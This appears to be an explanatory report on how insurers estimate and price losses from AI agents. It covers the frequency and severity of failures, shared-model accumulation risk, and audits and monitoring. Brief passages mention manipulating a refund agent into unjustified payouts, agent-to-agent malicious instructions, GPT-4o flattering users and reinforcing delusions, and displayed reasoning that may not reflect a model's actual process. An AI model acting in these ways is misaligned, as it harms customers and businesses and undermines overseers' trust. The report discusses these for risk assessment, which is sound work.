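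*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A test built from deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time. In 8 of 11 comparisons involving large changes, the method also gave a better estimate than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue. The model suspected it was being tested about as rarely in the replayed conversations as in real ones. OpenAI obtained these results on its own models, and an insurer needs to know the size of a change as well as its direction.

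The travel company could do the same with its own records by rerunning a few thousand past refund conversations whenever the vendor changes the model. The replay can't show how customers would have reacted to the new answers. Outsiders rarely have such records, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public collections of chats as a possible substitute.

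**Users who adapt** are the hardest problem to test for in advance, and there is little evidence about them. Jones and colleagues, for instance, assume that the people misusing a model do not learn from its answers. But suppose a customer finds a wording that always produces an unjustified refund and posts it on a travel forum. If one conversation in 1,000 then uses it, the agent makes 1,000 extra errors a year, which doubles its error rate. Paid losses would probably more than double, because these customers will pursue the money. If 20% succeed, the company has 200 more paid losses. Red teaming before launch might have found the wording, but a sample of ordinary conversations almost certainly would not have.

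### Incident databases and the missing count of uses

Incident databases record failures that happened in real use, so they avoid the problem of unrealistic tests. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects publicly reported cases, mostly from the media. But it doesn't record how many times the systems were used. A hundred reported failures would be alarming if businesses had held 10,000 conversations with their agents, but reassuring if they had held ten billion.

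Incident reporting is also uneven. More incidents get reported as public interest in AI grows, but journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is the larger problem, so they treat the database's count as a minimum. Businesses also have good reason not to disclose their agents' mistakes.

To work around the missing count, Trout and colleagues built an incident-to-usage index, which they compare to road deaths per mile driven. They combined four series on incidents: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic each publish on matters such as banned accounts and harmful content. For usage, they combined five series, including the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, the amount of text models process, and business spending on access to models. They scaled each series to equal 1 in 2023,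 then averaged the series in each group, giving business spending double weight.

By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. The researchers then removed one or two of the series at a time to check whether the result depended on them. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations, and the exception arose partly from missing data for 2023.

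The index is better evidence that AI use has grown quickly than that AI has become five times safer. Business spending on model access grew 25-fold, and newer models process far more text for the same task, so measured usage may have grown faster than the number of tasks. The incident series combine actual harm with harm that companies prevented and allegations in lawsuits. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%. This may understate the improvement, because better detection finds more violations.

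Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say the index gives neither an absolute failure rate nor the distribution of losses, so the travel company can't use the index to check its estimate of 50. At most, the index gives an insurer a reason to doubt that failure rates from 2023 still apply.

### Asking experts

Some failures are too rare or too new for tests or incident counts to give a frequency. Criminal misuse of AI is an example, because the number of attacks depends on what criminals decide to do as well as on what a model can do. For such failures, the research organisation SaferAI has tried using structured expert estimates, which nuclear regulators also use.

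*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of one step in an attack on a large American company, in which a criminal group develops malware and installs it. Professional forecasters had estimated that the criminals would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI. The researchers then showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if the criminals had an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The experts discussed their first estimates in their group and then revised them.

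The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered all the questions, and the researchers left out two who had misunderstood them.

The wide range came largely from a disagreement between two groups. For the second-hardest puzzle, the final estimates were 55–60% in one group and 33% in the other. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought that puzzles are neat and isolated while real malware has to work in a messy environment, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. The experts agreed about what the model could do, so testing it on more puzzles would not settle how much it would help criminals. Murray and colleagues recommend studies that directly measure how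 much AI helps people carry out realistic tasks.

SaferAI then extended the method, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out in general form, to nine kinds of cyberattack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues calculate the expected yearly damage from each kind of attack as follows:

expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

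An attacker has to get through several steps in a row, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of each step. The researchers first estimated each quantity without AI, then estimated how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Each estimate came with a range. A computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of possible losses.

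Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts. The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated fall in the other two may be partly due to the simulated experts, whose ranges were often narrower than those in the original estimates and so excluded the largest losses.

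In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. Such gaps are likely because the estimates are multiplied together. If one person's estimate of each of the four quantities is twice another's, their results will differ by a factor of 16. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

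In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the work, one critic argues against breaking the problem into so many parts, and for describing a model to experts and asking them directly how much damage it will do each year. Attackers will make many more attempts if attacks pay well, and defenders will spend more if losses mount. Experts can account for this in an overall judgement, but SaferAI's calculation treats the quantities as independent and defences as fixed. SaferAI replies that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where experts disagree, whereas people giving one overall figure may be imagining quite different scenarios. The critic's argument seems stronger for an insurer that needs a total, and SaferAI's seems stronger for anyone deciding which safeguard to buy. SaferAI would like to compare the two methods, but estimating one scenario with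 human experts took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

Later work shows how much the method depends on its inputs. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied a similar calculation to cyberattacks and biological weapons. They had to supply their own illustrative values for many of the cyberattack inputs, and they found too little evidence on biological weapons to support any number.

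Insurance claims offer a partial check on the cyber estimates. Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026), which summarises the cyber insurer's own claims, reports no losses in the first half of 2026 from attacks specific to AI, such as manipulating a company's AI agent. Phishing, other deception and transfer fraud caused 85.3% of losses in that period, up from 17.7% two years earlier. Resilience believes AI has made these old methods more convincing, which fits SaferAI's finding that AI helps most with simple phishing attacks. But the share of losses from incidents at suppliers fell from 81.5% to 2.3% over the same two years, so the share from phishing and fraud would have risen sharply even if those losses had not grown.

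Expert judgement may be more immediately useful to the travel company in checking its assumption that 5% of errors lead to a paid loss. The company could ask its complaints staff and lawyers for separate estimates, let them compare their reasons, and then ask for new estimates.

### Revising the estimate as claims arrive

Once the agent is in use, the company begins to learn its loss rate directly. Xu and colleagues note that AI agents have no history of settled claims yet, so an insurer has to start with tests and judgement and give them less weight as claims come in.

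A simple way to combine test results with real losses is to express the test result as if it were claims experience. Three errors in 3,000 conversations, of which 5% cost money, imply the same loss rate as 3 paid losses in 60,000 conversations, and carry about as much information if the 5% is right. If the first 250,000 real conversations then lead to 20 paid losses, the combined total is 23 losses in 310,000 conversations. That is about 74 losses a year, with a 95% range of roughly 47 to 107. The estimate has risen from 50, and the range is much narrower than the original 10 to 146.

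The original estimate implied 12 or 13 paid losses in that period, so 20 suggests the estimate may be too low. Either the agent makes more errors than the test suggested or more than 5% of its errors cost money. The company can find out which by checking a random sample of the agent's real conversations for errors. If the agent is making more errors, it needs repair, but if customers are claiming more often, better handling of complaints may do more good.

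A low number of claims is weaker evidence of a low failure rate early on, because claims take time to arrive. The Air Canada case took more than a year to reach a decision, so an insurer that counted only settled claims after three months would have missed it. Insurers should therefore either wait before counting recent conversations or add an allowance for claims that customers have yet to make.

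Old claims also become less useful for predicting losses when the agent changes. After a major update, the insurer might give the old record half weight, counting the 20 losses in 250,000 conversations as 10 in 125,000, and ask the company to repeat its test on the new version. How much weight to give old claims is a matter of judgement. Trout and colleagues expect AI to change so quickly that claims records will keep going out of date, and they want insurers to keep testing agents even after they have plenty of claims data.

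## Estimating how large losses will be and how many can strike together

The travel company expects 50 paid losses a year from its refund agent. Each costs $4,000 on average, including compensation, staff time and legal fees, so the expected total is $200,000 a year.

These everyday errors arise one conversation at a time. The company could also lose a lot at once if its vendor releases a faulty update of the model behind the agent. Suppose the new version makes wrong promises in a quarter of refund conversations and nobody notices for 22 days. In that time the agent handles about 60,000 conversations and makes 15,000 serious errors. If 5% of them lead to paid losses of $4,000 each, the update costs the company $3 million. A 2% chance of such an update each year adds $60,000 to the expected loss:

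(50 × $4,000) + (2% × $3,000,000) = $260,000 a year

The company will pay about $200,000 in 49 years out of 50 and about $3.2 million in the other. It will almost never pay exactly the average, which is about $260,000 a year.

### Where severity figures come from

The company can start with its own accounts, which show what it cost when staff misquoted the refund rules before it had an agent. Those figures may be too low for the new risk. A clerk who misunderstands a rule misleads a few customers, but an agent can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people, who can then sue as a group.

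Court awards and settlements show what more serious failures cost. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, written by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for the risk-modelling firm CyberCube, lists several examples. Deloitte refunded part of a fee of about A$440,000 after its report for the Australian government turned out to contain citations an AI model had made up. The robotaxi company Cruise paid between $8 million and $12 million after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A jury awarded $243 million against Tesla over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system.

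Public cases are a skewed sample because companies settle many claims confidentially and journalists prefer to report the large ones. The average of the known cases is therefore probably too high for a refund dispute. Xu and colleagues gathered 31 public loss events, many of them ordinary cyberattacks and software failures, to check the scale of their assumptions. Their customer support events range from Air Canada's $812 (Canadian dollars, which they appear to have counted as American) to a $292 million data breach at the retailer Target, so they give little information about the average loss.

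Some losses can't exceed the value of what the agent can reach, and red teaming shows how close to that limit an attacker could get. If testers trick the refund agent into paying out $2,000 and nothing stops them from repeating the trick, 500 requests in one night would cost $1 million. Capping the agent's payments at $50,000 a day would cut that worst case by 95%, even if the agent made as many mistakes.

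Where none of this evidence exists, insurers rely on opinion. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed underwriters in the Lloyd's insurance market in mid-2025 because it lacked credible claims data, and published the results in *Understanding AI Exposures* (2026). Of four AI loss scenarios, the underwriters gave the highest rating to one in professional indemnity, which covers clients' losses from bad professional work. They rated the potential impact of a product recall as "minimal" and that of an accident and health scenario as "low". The association asked them to assume that each loss was insured, so the ratings don't show how much insurers would pay under their current policy wordings.

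### Why an average can mislead

The average loss can be far from the size of any actual loss. Suppose 45 customers settle for $1,000 each, four disputes cost $10,000 each because lawyers get involved, and one group claim costs $115,000. These 50 losses total $200,000 and average $4,000. The group claim makes up more than half of the total, and without it the average falls to about $1,700. If such a claim arrives once a year on average, more than a third of years will have none. A company with only one year of records could therefore easily set aside less than half of what it needs.

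Losses have a heavy tail when rare, very large ones make up much of the total. For agents that do financial work, Xu and colleagues assume a distribution in which half the losses are below $163,000 but the average is $501,000. About 77% of losses are smaller than the average, and one in 100 exceeds $5 million.

With an even heavier tail, the average loss may never stabilize, however many losses are recorded. Suppose losses above $10 million are a tenth as common as losses above $1 million, losses above $100 million are a tenth as common again, and so on. Each tenfold step in size then adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the average depends on how large a loss can get. Insurers can't estimate that maximum from records of small claims. They can avoid needing it by limiting what they pay, but then somebody else bears the losses above the limit.

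Trout and colleagues believe the worst AI losses are growing. They contrast the Air Canada award with recent lawsuits over deaths, which they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They warn that if one loss can exceed everything else an insurer covers, each new policy adds to the risk of catastrophe faster than it adds premiums. Their examples show that the largest losses have increased, but this would probably happen as AI use grew even if the typical failure were no worse.

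### From an agent's log to an expected claim

An average severity hides differences between customers. The same command can be harmless on a test system and ruinous on a bank's live database. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate the loss for each run of an agent separately, using the log of its actions, which they call a trace. Their method has six steps:

1. Software sorts the logged actions into classes, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting.
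2. Each action gets a score based on how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when in the run it happens, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. The software multiplies this score by a measure of irreversibility, which is 0 for reading a file, 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion.
3. The score for the whole run, *R*, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average for the worst fifth of actions. One dangerous action can therefore outweigh many safe ones.
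4. A formula turns the run's score into a probability of loss: *p* = 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6*R*)).
5. The customer's assets and the type of task determine how much a failure would cost.
6. The contract terms turn the loss into a claim. The insurer subtracts the deductible, caps the rest at the limit, and makes reductions for any share the customer agreed to bear and for weak evidence that the agent was to blame. Multiplying the result by the probability gives the expected claim.

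In their worked example, a coding agent must fix how a program reads dates and then update a customer's live database. Eight of its ten actions only read or test, and these score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081, and updating the live database without a trial run scores 0.621. The whole run scores 0.29, which gives a 22.1% chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. A $2,000 deductible would reduce the insurer's expected payment to about $6,000, before any other adjustment.

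Since nearly all the risk comes from one action, a monitoring system could pause the agent before that action and ask a person to check it. In the example, the system does this when the probability of loss exceeds 15% and the next action is hard to reverse.

The example also shows how sensitive the result is to small choices. The worst fifth of ten actions is two actions, but the calculation uses only the worst one. Averaging the worst two, as the method specifies, lowers the probability to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800, so the agent would have updated the database without a check.

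### How far to trust the trace-based method

Xu and colleagues first tested the method on 25,000 simulated runs for four kinds of customer. A single price for all customers differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for trace-based prices. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per run and undercharged some financial customers by as much as $55,000.

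The main weakness of this test is that the researchers generated the losses using their own rules. For each run, they drew a true probability of failure and generated the action scores from it with some random noise. They then multiplied the same probability by an average severity from their own table to get the loss that the price had to match. The method therefore had to recover the probability from scores that were derived from it.

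In the simulation, the method ranked runs by risk, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one. It was far less reliable on real coding runs, which it ranked correctly only about 64% of the time. The fall from $17,700 to $569 is good evidence that a single price works badly when customers differ greatly, but it is no evidence that an insurer could predict real claims to within $569.

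Xu and colleagues also had experts check the method's labels for 300 real coding runs, and 295 labels needed no change. But the second expert reviewed labels that were already filled in, which makes agreement more likely than labeling from scratch would. The reviewers gave the reasoning behind the loss estimates a plain "yes" in only 53.7% of cases and at least a "partial" in the rest. The researchers acknowledge that the check doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

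A third test used 1,000 real coding runs and measured tail loss as the average loss in the worst 5% of runs. Reviewing the 18.8% of runs where a check seemed worth its cost reduced the tail loss by 72%, to about $3,100. Reviewing every run that used a dangerous type of tool meant checking more runs (25.7%) and left a higher tail loss of about $5,000. Nobody stopped an agent in these runs, and the researchers calculated the savings by assuming how much of a loss a review would prevent. The comparison between the two review policies is therefore more informative than the 72% figure. Accurate pricing alone did not reduce the tail loss, because a premium only transfers a loss to someone else.

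Xu and colleagues conclude that only agents with a defined role are insurable, but the proof they base this on shows only how many past cases are enough for trace-based prices to beat a single price. It doesn't show that other agents are impossible to price. Xu and colleagues accept that prediction may be possible in principle for those agents, but object that, in practice, neither the insurer nor the customer could check which activities the price covers.

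That is a good reason to write a defined role into a policy, but an insurer can also cover a risk it understands poorly if it keeps the coverage limit low. A defined role may also be hard to enforce. Trout and colleagues consider agents inherently general-purpose, even when their developers try to restrict what they can do.

### When one cause produces many losses

Accumulation risk can bankrupt even an insurer that estimates every policyholder's expected loss correctly. If 1,000 firms like the travel company each have a 2% yearly chance of losing $3 million to a faulty model update, their expected total loss is $60 million a year (1,000 × 2% × $3 million). That average is the same whether the firms use 1,000 unrelated models or all use the same one, but a year's losses can be further from it when they share a model.

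| | Independent losses | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total per year | $60 million | $60 million |
| Standard deviation | $13 million | $420 million |
| Typical year | About 20 firms lose $3 million each | No losses |
| Worst year in 200 | About $96 million | $3 billion |

The standard deviation measures how widely yearly totals spread around their average. For one firm, it is $3 million × √(0.02 × 0.98), or $420,000. For 1,000 firms, it is only √1,000, or about 32, times as large if losses are independent, because high losses at some firms and low losses at others partly cancel out, but 1,000 times as large if one failure hits every firm.

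Xu and colleagues prove that when losses share a cause, selling more policies can't reduce the uncertainty per policy below a fixed amount. In this example, that amount is $420,000 per firm, seven times the expected loss of $60,000.

The everyday refund errors are much easier to pool. They would cost the 1,000 firms $200 million a year in total. If each firm's losses followed the breakdown above and were independent, the standard deviation of that total would be only about $4 million. Faulty updates make up less than a quarter of the expected loss, but they cause almost all of the uncertainty if the firms share a model.

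Using several providers partly reduces the risk. If the 1,000 firms were divided equally among three models that failed independently, the standard deviation would fall from $420 million to about $240 million. The chance of some shared failure would rise from 2% to 5.9% a year, but a single failure would cost $1 billion. A $3 billion loss would require all three models to fail in the same year.

### How much companies have in common

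The real market is close to this example. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of foundation model deployments. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, so even companies that use different models may depend on the same data centres.

Providers have already made changes that affected many customers at once. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, but reversed the change a week later because the model flattered users and reinforced their delusions. Customers can also lose access to a model. According to Laux and colleagues, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release, and the model did not return until 1 July.

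Conventional software provides a precedent for losses from a bad update. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) notes that a faulty security update disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024. Delta Air Lines alone put its losses at $500 million, a figure that others dispute.

Trout and colleagues point to two things that reduce the risk. Each provider offers several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and most companies that build AI applications keep a backup with another provider. A backup is most useful when a model stops working altogether, but Trout and colleagues note that failing agents often appear healthy. If the refund agent keeps answering politely but gets the rules wrong, nobody will know to switch to the backup.

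Companies can also suffer similar losses without sharing a provider. Cueto describes a report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that distinguishes concentration, where many companies rely on the same provider, from correlation, where separate systems fail in the same way because they share data, design or decision rules. The report sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. It draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich executives, so it is better evidence of how an insurer thinks about the problem than of how often such failures happen.

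The way people use AI can make losses more correlated. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, argues that AI can improve the average decision while making rare, extreme losses more likely, because employees defer to it even when it is wrong. For example, ten clerks who all trust the same agent will repeat its mistake about the refund rules, whereas clerks who each misunderstood the rules differently would make different mistakes and catch some of each other's.

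A court can also raise many companies' losses at once. Trout and colleagues write that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. If a ruling made it easier for customers to enforce a chatbot's promises, the share of errors that lead to a paid loss might rise from 5% to 10%. The travel company's everyday losses would then double to $400,000 a year. Every competitor under the same law would also see its everyday losses double, whichever model it used.

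Other shared causes of loss remain more speculative. Researchers have written malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another, but Trout and colleagues know of no major loss from such an attack. They add that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, which gives hidden flaws less time to accumulate.

### Accumulation scenarios

Insurers use catastrophe models to simulate events such as hurricanes and cyberattacks and estimate their cost across all policies. Work on AI has mostly not reached that stage. Laux and colleagues describe six families of AI events, one of which covers the failure or withdrawal of a widely used model, but don't estimate what any would cost an insurer. One obstacle is that an outside scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, but can't easily show what it uses Claude for. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic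 risk from AI model failures* that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, also finds the risk hard to model with existing methods.

The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) lists more specific scenarios, by type of insurance. In one, an airport's AI system for baggage, ticketing or passenger information fails and delays flights, which could lead many travellers to claim for cancelled trips on the same day. The list describes how losses would arise, but insurers also need to know how large they would be. Trout and colleagues want every scenario to include a probable maximum loss and the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years, as Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have provided for cyberattacks.

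An insurer can make its own rough estimate of the losses from a failure that affects many policyholders at once. Suppose 400 of its 1,000 policyholders use the same model and a faulty update goes out. If 100 of them switch to a backup before the update does any harm, and the other 300 lose $3 million each, the losses total $900 million. All of these inputs are uncertain, but the calculation shows that the insurer should first find out how many policyholders depend on the model and how quickly they could stop using it.

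Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same providers. According to Cueto, the Zurich report recommends that companies map their dependence on AI beyond their direct suppliers and test whether they could switch to an alternative. For now, insurers mostly contain the risk with low coverage limits and exclusions for large failures at model providers. The travel company's policy could therefore cover the $200,000 of everyday losses but not the $3 million loss from the update.

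## Audits, standards and disclosures that outsiders can rely on

The travel company's estimate relies on facts that an insurer cannot see, such as the agent's error rate, its payment limit and how long staff would take to notice a faulty update. The company knows some of these facts, and the vendor that built the agent knows more, including unpublished test results. A favourable estimate helps the vendor sell agents and lowers the company's premium.

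An estimate can be too low even if nobody lies. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 0.1% and the vendor runs the 3,000-conversation test five times. Each run should produce about three errors, but there is a 67% chance that at least one run produces one error or none. If the vendor reports only a run with one error, the insurer will expect about 17 paid losses a year instead of 50, and $67,000 of everyday losses instead of $200,000. Tomei and colleagues cite a study that found 43 "questionable research practices" of this kind, which misrepresent what AI systems can do but don't amount to misconduct.

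Outsiders can get better information, but it costs money. The audit and monitoring costs below are rough estimates from *Frontier AI Auditing* for developers of the most advanced models.

| Source | Cost | Access needed | What it can reveal | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Staff time | None | Whatever the company chooses to publish | Report the best test run |
| Questionnaire | Staff time on both sides | None | Which safeguards the company says it has | Answer "yes" for a safeguard that barely works |
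| Certificate | A fee and several weeks' work | Documents and settings, sometimes the agent itself | Whether the company met a fixed list of requirements | Certify a narrow version of the product, or pick a lenient auditor |
| Independent audit | $300,000 to over $1 million | Unpublished models, records and staff | Gaps between policy and practice | Hide problems where the auditor is unlikely to look |
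| Continuous monitoring | Up to several million dollars a year, but far less for a single agent | Live records of what the system does | Failures in real use, and changes to the system | Keep some activity out of the records |

An insurer can choose the questions in a questionnaire, and a customer that answers falsely can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the cyber policy of an American electronics manufacturer that had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. But Travelers discovered the overstatement only after a ransomware attack, so it had set the premium using inaccurate answers despite the threat of cancellation.

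Customers may also sincerely overestimate how well they manage AI risk, and insurers may believe them. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap gives reason to doubt the underwriters' judgment but doesn't measure their error.

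### The AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC-1 is the standard of AIUC, the start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* and the 15 July 2026 version of the standard to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That version has 51 active requirements: 15 on accountability, 12 on safety, 10 on security, eight on data and privacy, four on reliability and two on harm to society. Under each requirement, AIUC lists expected and optional controls.

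AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as an example. The travel company would have to show that its agent can use only approved payment tools, within set limits, and that it keeps a record of each use. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. The requirements on hallucinations cover a different failure, in which the agent promises a refund that the rules do not allow.

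Outside experts must test the agent at least every three months for hallucinations, tool misuse, harmful answers, answers on subjects outside its job, and any other risks specific to its use. The company must also arrange adversarial testing, such as attempts to manipulate the agent, at least every three months. An auditor reassesses the controls every year.

AIUC runs the technical tests, while firms it has accredited audit the controls. Schellman became the first accredited firm in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). The standards body BSI also offers these audits, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Another audit firm, Sensiba, describes the work as a review of the agent's code, configuration and logs.

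The company that wants the certificate chooses and pays the auditor. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that the company also decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. The travel company could have a version of its agent certified that only answers questions, and then deploy one that also pays refunds. A buyer or insurer would have to compare the scope of the audit with the system in use.

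CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says AIUC-1 certification can take as little as five to ten weeks for an organisation that already has rules for governing AI. *AIUC-1 Certification*, from the customer service company Fin, says a successful applicant receives a certificate, a marketing badge and a full audit report with test results. An insurer needs the report because the badge doesn't show whether the agent barely passed.

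Uptake of certification is growing from a small base. In August 2026 KPMG (2026) announced that an agent it had developed had been certified after more than 900 technical tests, and named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other certified companies. The announcement does not give the number of tests the agent failed. Many of the tests were deliberate attacks, so even the full results would be a poor guide to how often the agent fails in normal use. KPMG is itself a large audit firm, and AIUC's co-founder said the certification could lead to "a broader assurance relationship".

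In October the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in offering what the two call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The review combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used report on a supplier's general controls, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). Accountants have long experience of auditing, but the Journal of Accountancy has reported warnings from within the profession that a push for "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports threatens their quality and objectivity.

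### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and correct problems. The current edition dates from December 2023. Certified organisations include KPMG's Australian and American firms and Anthropic.

The standard sets no maximum error rate, so the travel company could hold a valid certificate while its agent misled one customer in 100. A careful organisation probably has fewer failures on average, but an insurer would need claims data to say how many fewer. For now, the insurer can only record whether the applicant has the certificate.

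ISO/IEC 42001 has a stronger system for supervising auditors than AIUC-1 does. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding ISO 42001* explains that recognised accreditation authorities oversee the firms that issue accredited certificates. In 2025 a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, set rules for those firms, and BSI describes these as the first such rules for AI. AIUC-1 has no equivalent outside authority, because AIUC accredits its own auditors. An insurer choosing between the two certificates therefore has to weigh AIUC-1's better evidence about the agent against ISO/IEC 42001's better supervision of the auditor.

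### AVERI's levels of assurance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, wants outsiders to audit the developers of the most advanced models. Its proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, argues that auditors should examine the whole company. A developer may run its public chatbot safely while its staff use a more powerful model with fewer safeguards, and an audit of the chatbot alone would miss this. The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

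- **AAL-1** takes weeks or a few months and costs about $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors test one system, mostly from the outside, and rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can find glaring faults but not concealment.
- **AAL-2** takes months and costs about $1 million or more. Auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, read internal records, interview staff and confirm that customers are using the same model. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting, such as publishing the best of five test runs, but they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.
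- **AAL-3** lasts for years and gives auditors full access to models, records and staff. They can detect most concealment, and somebody other than the audited company has to pay them.
- **AAL-4** is meant to catch determined deception, for example by a country that has signed a treaty on AI. Auditors would inspect hardware and make unannounced visits.

The last two might each cost several million dollars a year. AVERI recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, it knew of pilots only at AAL-1. It expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and considered AAL-4 infeasible with current technology.

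The travel company couldn't justify such an audit at these prices, because its whole expected loss is $260,000 a year. But if 1,000 companies that use the same model shared a $1 million audit, each would pay $1,000. Together they expect to lose $60 million a year to faulty updates, so an audit of how the developer releases updates would pay for itself if it prevented less than 2% of that loss. No single company has much reason to commission it, because the other 999 would benefit for free.

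AVERI's list of risks covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects, but leaves out failures that don't cause very significant harm. An insurer could use an audit of these risks to judge the chance of a serious failure at the developer, but not to price the risk of wrong refunds.

AVERI is also connected to the insurance business. AIUC is among its funders, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, and AVERI staff co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. An endorsement of audits from one of the two organisations therefore adds little to an endorsement from the other, though the connection does not make the proposal wrong.

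### Monitoring between audits

An audit describes a system as it was on a particular day. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a new model, new tools, higher payment limits and a different group of customers. It also concedes that a provider's certificate does not show whether a customer has set up the system properly.

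Monitoring can catch a large change at little cost. Suppose the travel company checks 20 random conversations a day. If a faulty update raises the error rate to 25%, the chance of seeing no errors on the first day is 0.3%. Stopping the agent after one day instead of 22 would cut the loss from $3 million to about $140,000. At a 2% chance of such an update each year, the expected annual loss falls from $60,000 to less than $3,000.

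The same check is nearly useless for detecting small changes. If the error rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, checking 20 conversations a day would find about 15 errors in a year instead of seven, and by then the company would already have paid for the extra errors.

The insurer should choose the sample of conversations, since a company could otherwise pick the ones that make it look best. The insurer also needs detailed records, and AIUC recommends logging what the agent received, which tools it used, who approved its actions and what resulted. AIUC warns against relying on the reasoning a model displays, because it may not match how the model reached its answer. Companies may resist keeping such detailed logs for fear of lawsuits.

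### What companies should disclose, and what the law requires

Tomei and colleagues want developers to publish comparable information in seven areas, though not all of it would help someone estimate a loss.

| Area | What developers would disclose | Could an underwriter or analyst put a number on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where the data came from and how people labelled it | Partly: a count of unlicensed works would help to estimate copyright claims |
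| Energy | Efficiency of data centres and sources of power | Yes, as a running cost, but not as a loss from failures |
| Computing power | Quarterly spending on training, safety work and running models | Yes for the spending, but not for its effect on losses |
| Intended behaviour | What the model should do and how the developer trains it to do so | No, but it helps to define an error |
| Interpretability | Methods for understanding the model, its architecture and known biases | No |
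| Open-source practices | Shared code and data, possible misuse, licences | Rarely: a count of cases needs a count of uses |
| Adversarial testing | Risks found, and the scale, frequency and results of tests | Yes for severity, rarely for frequency |

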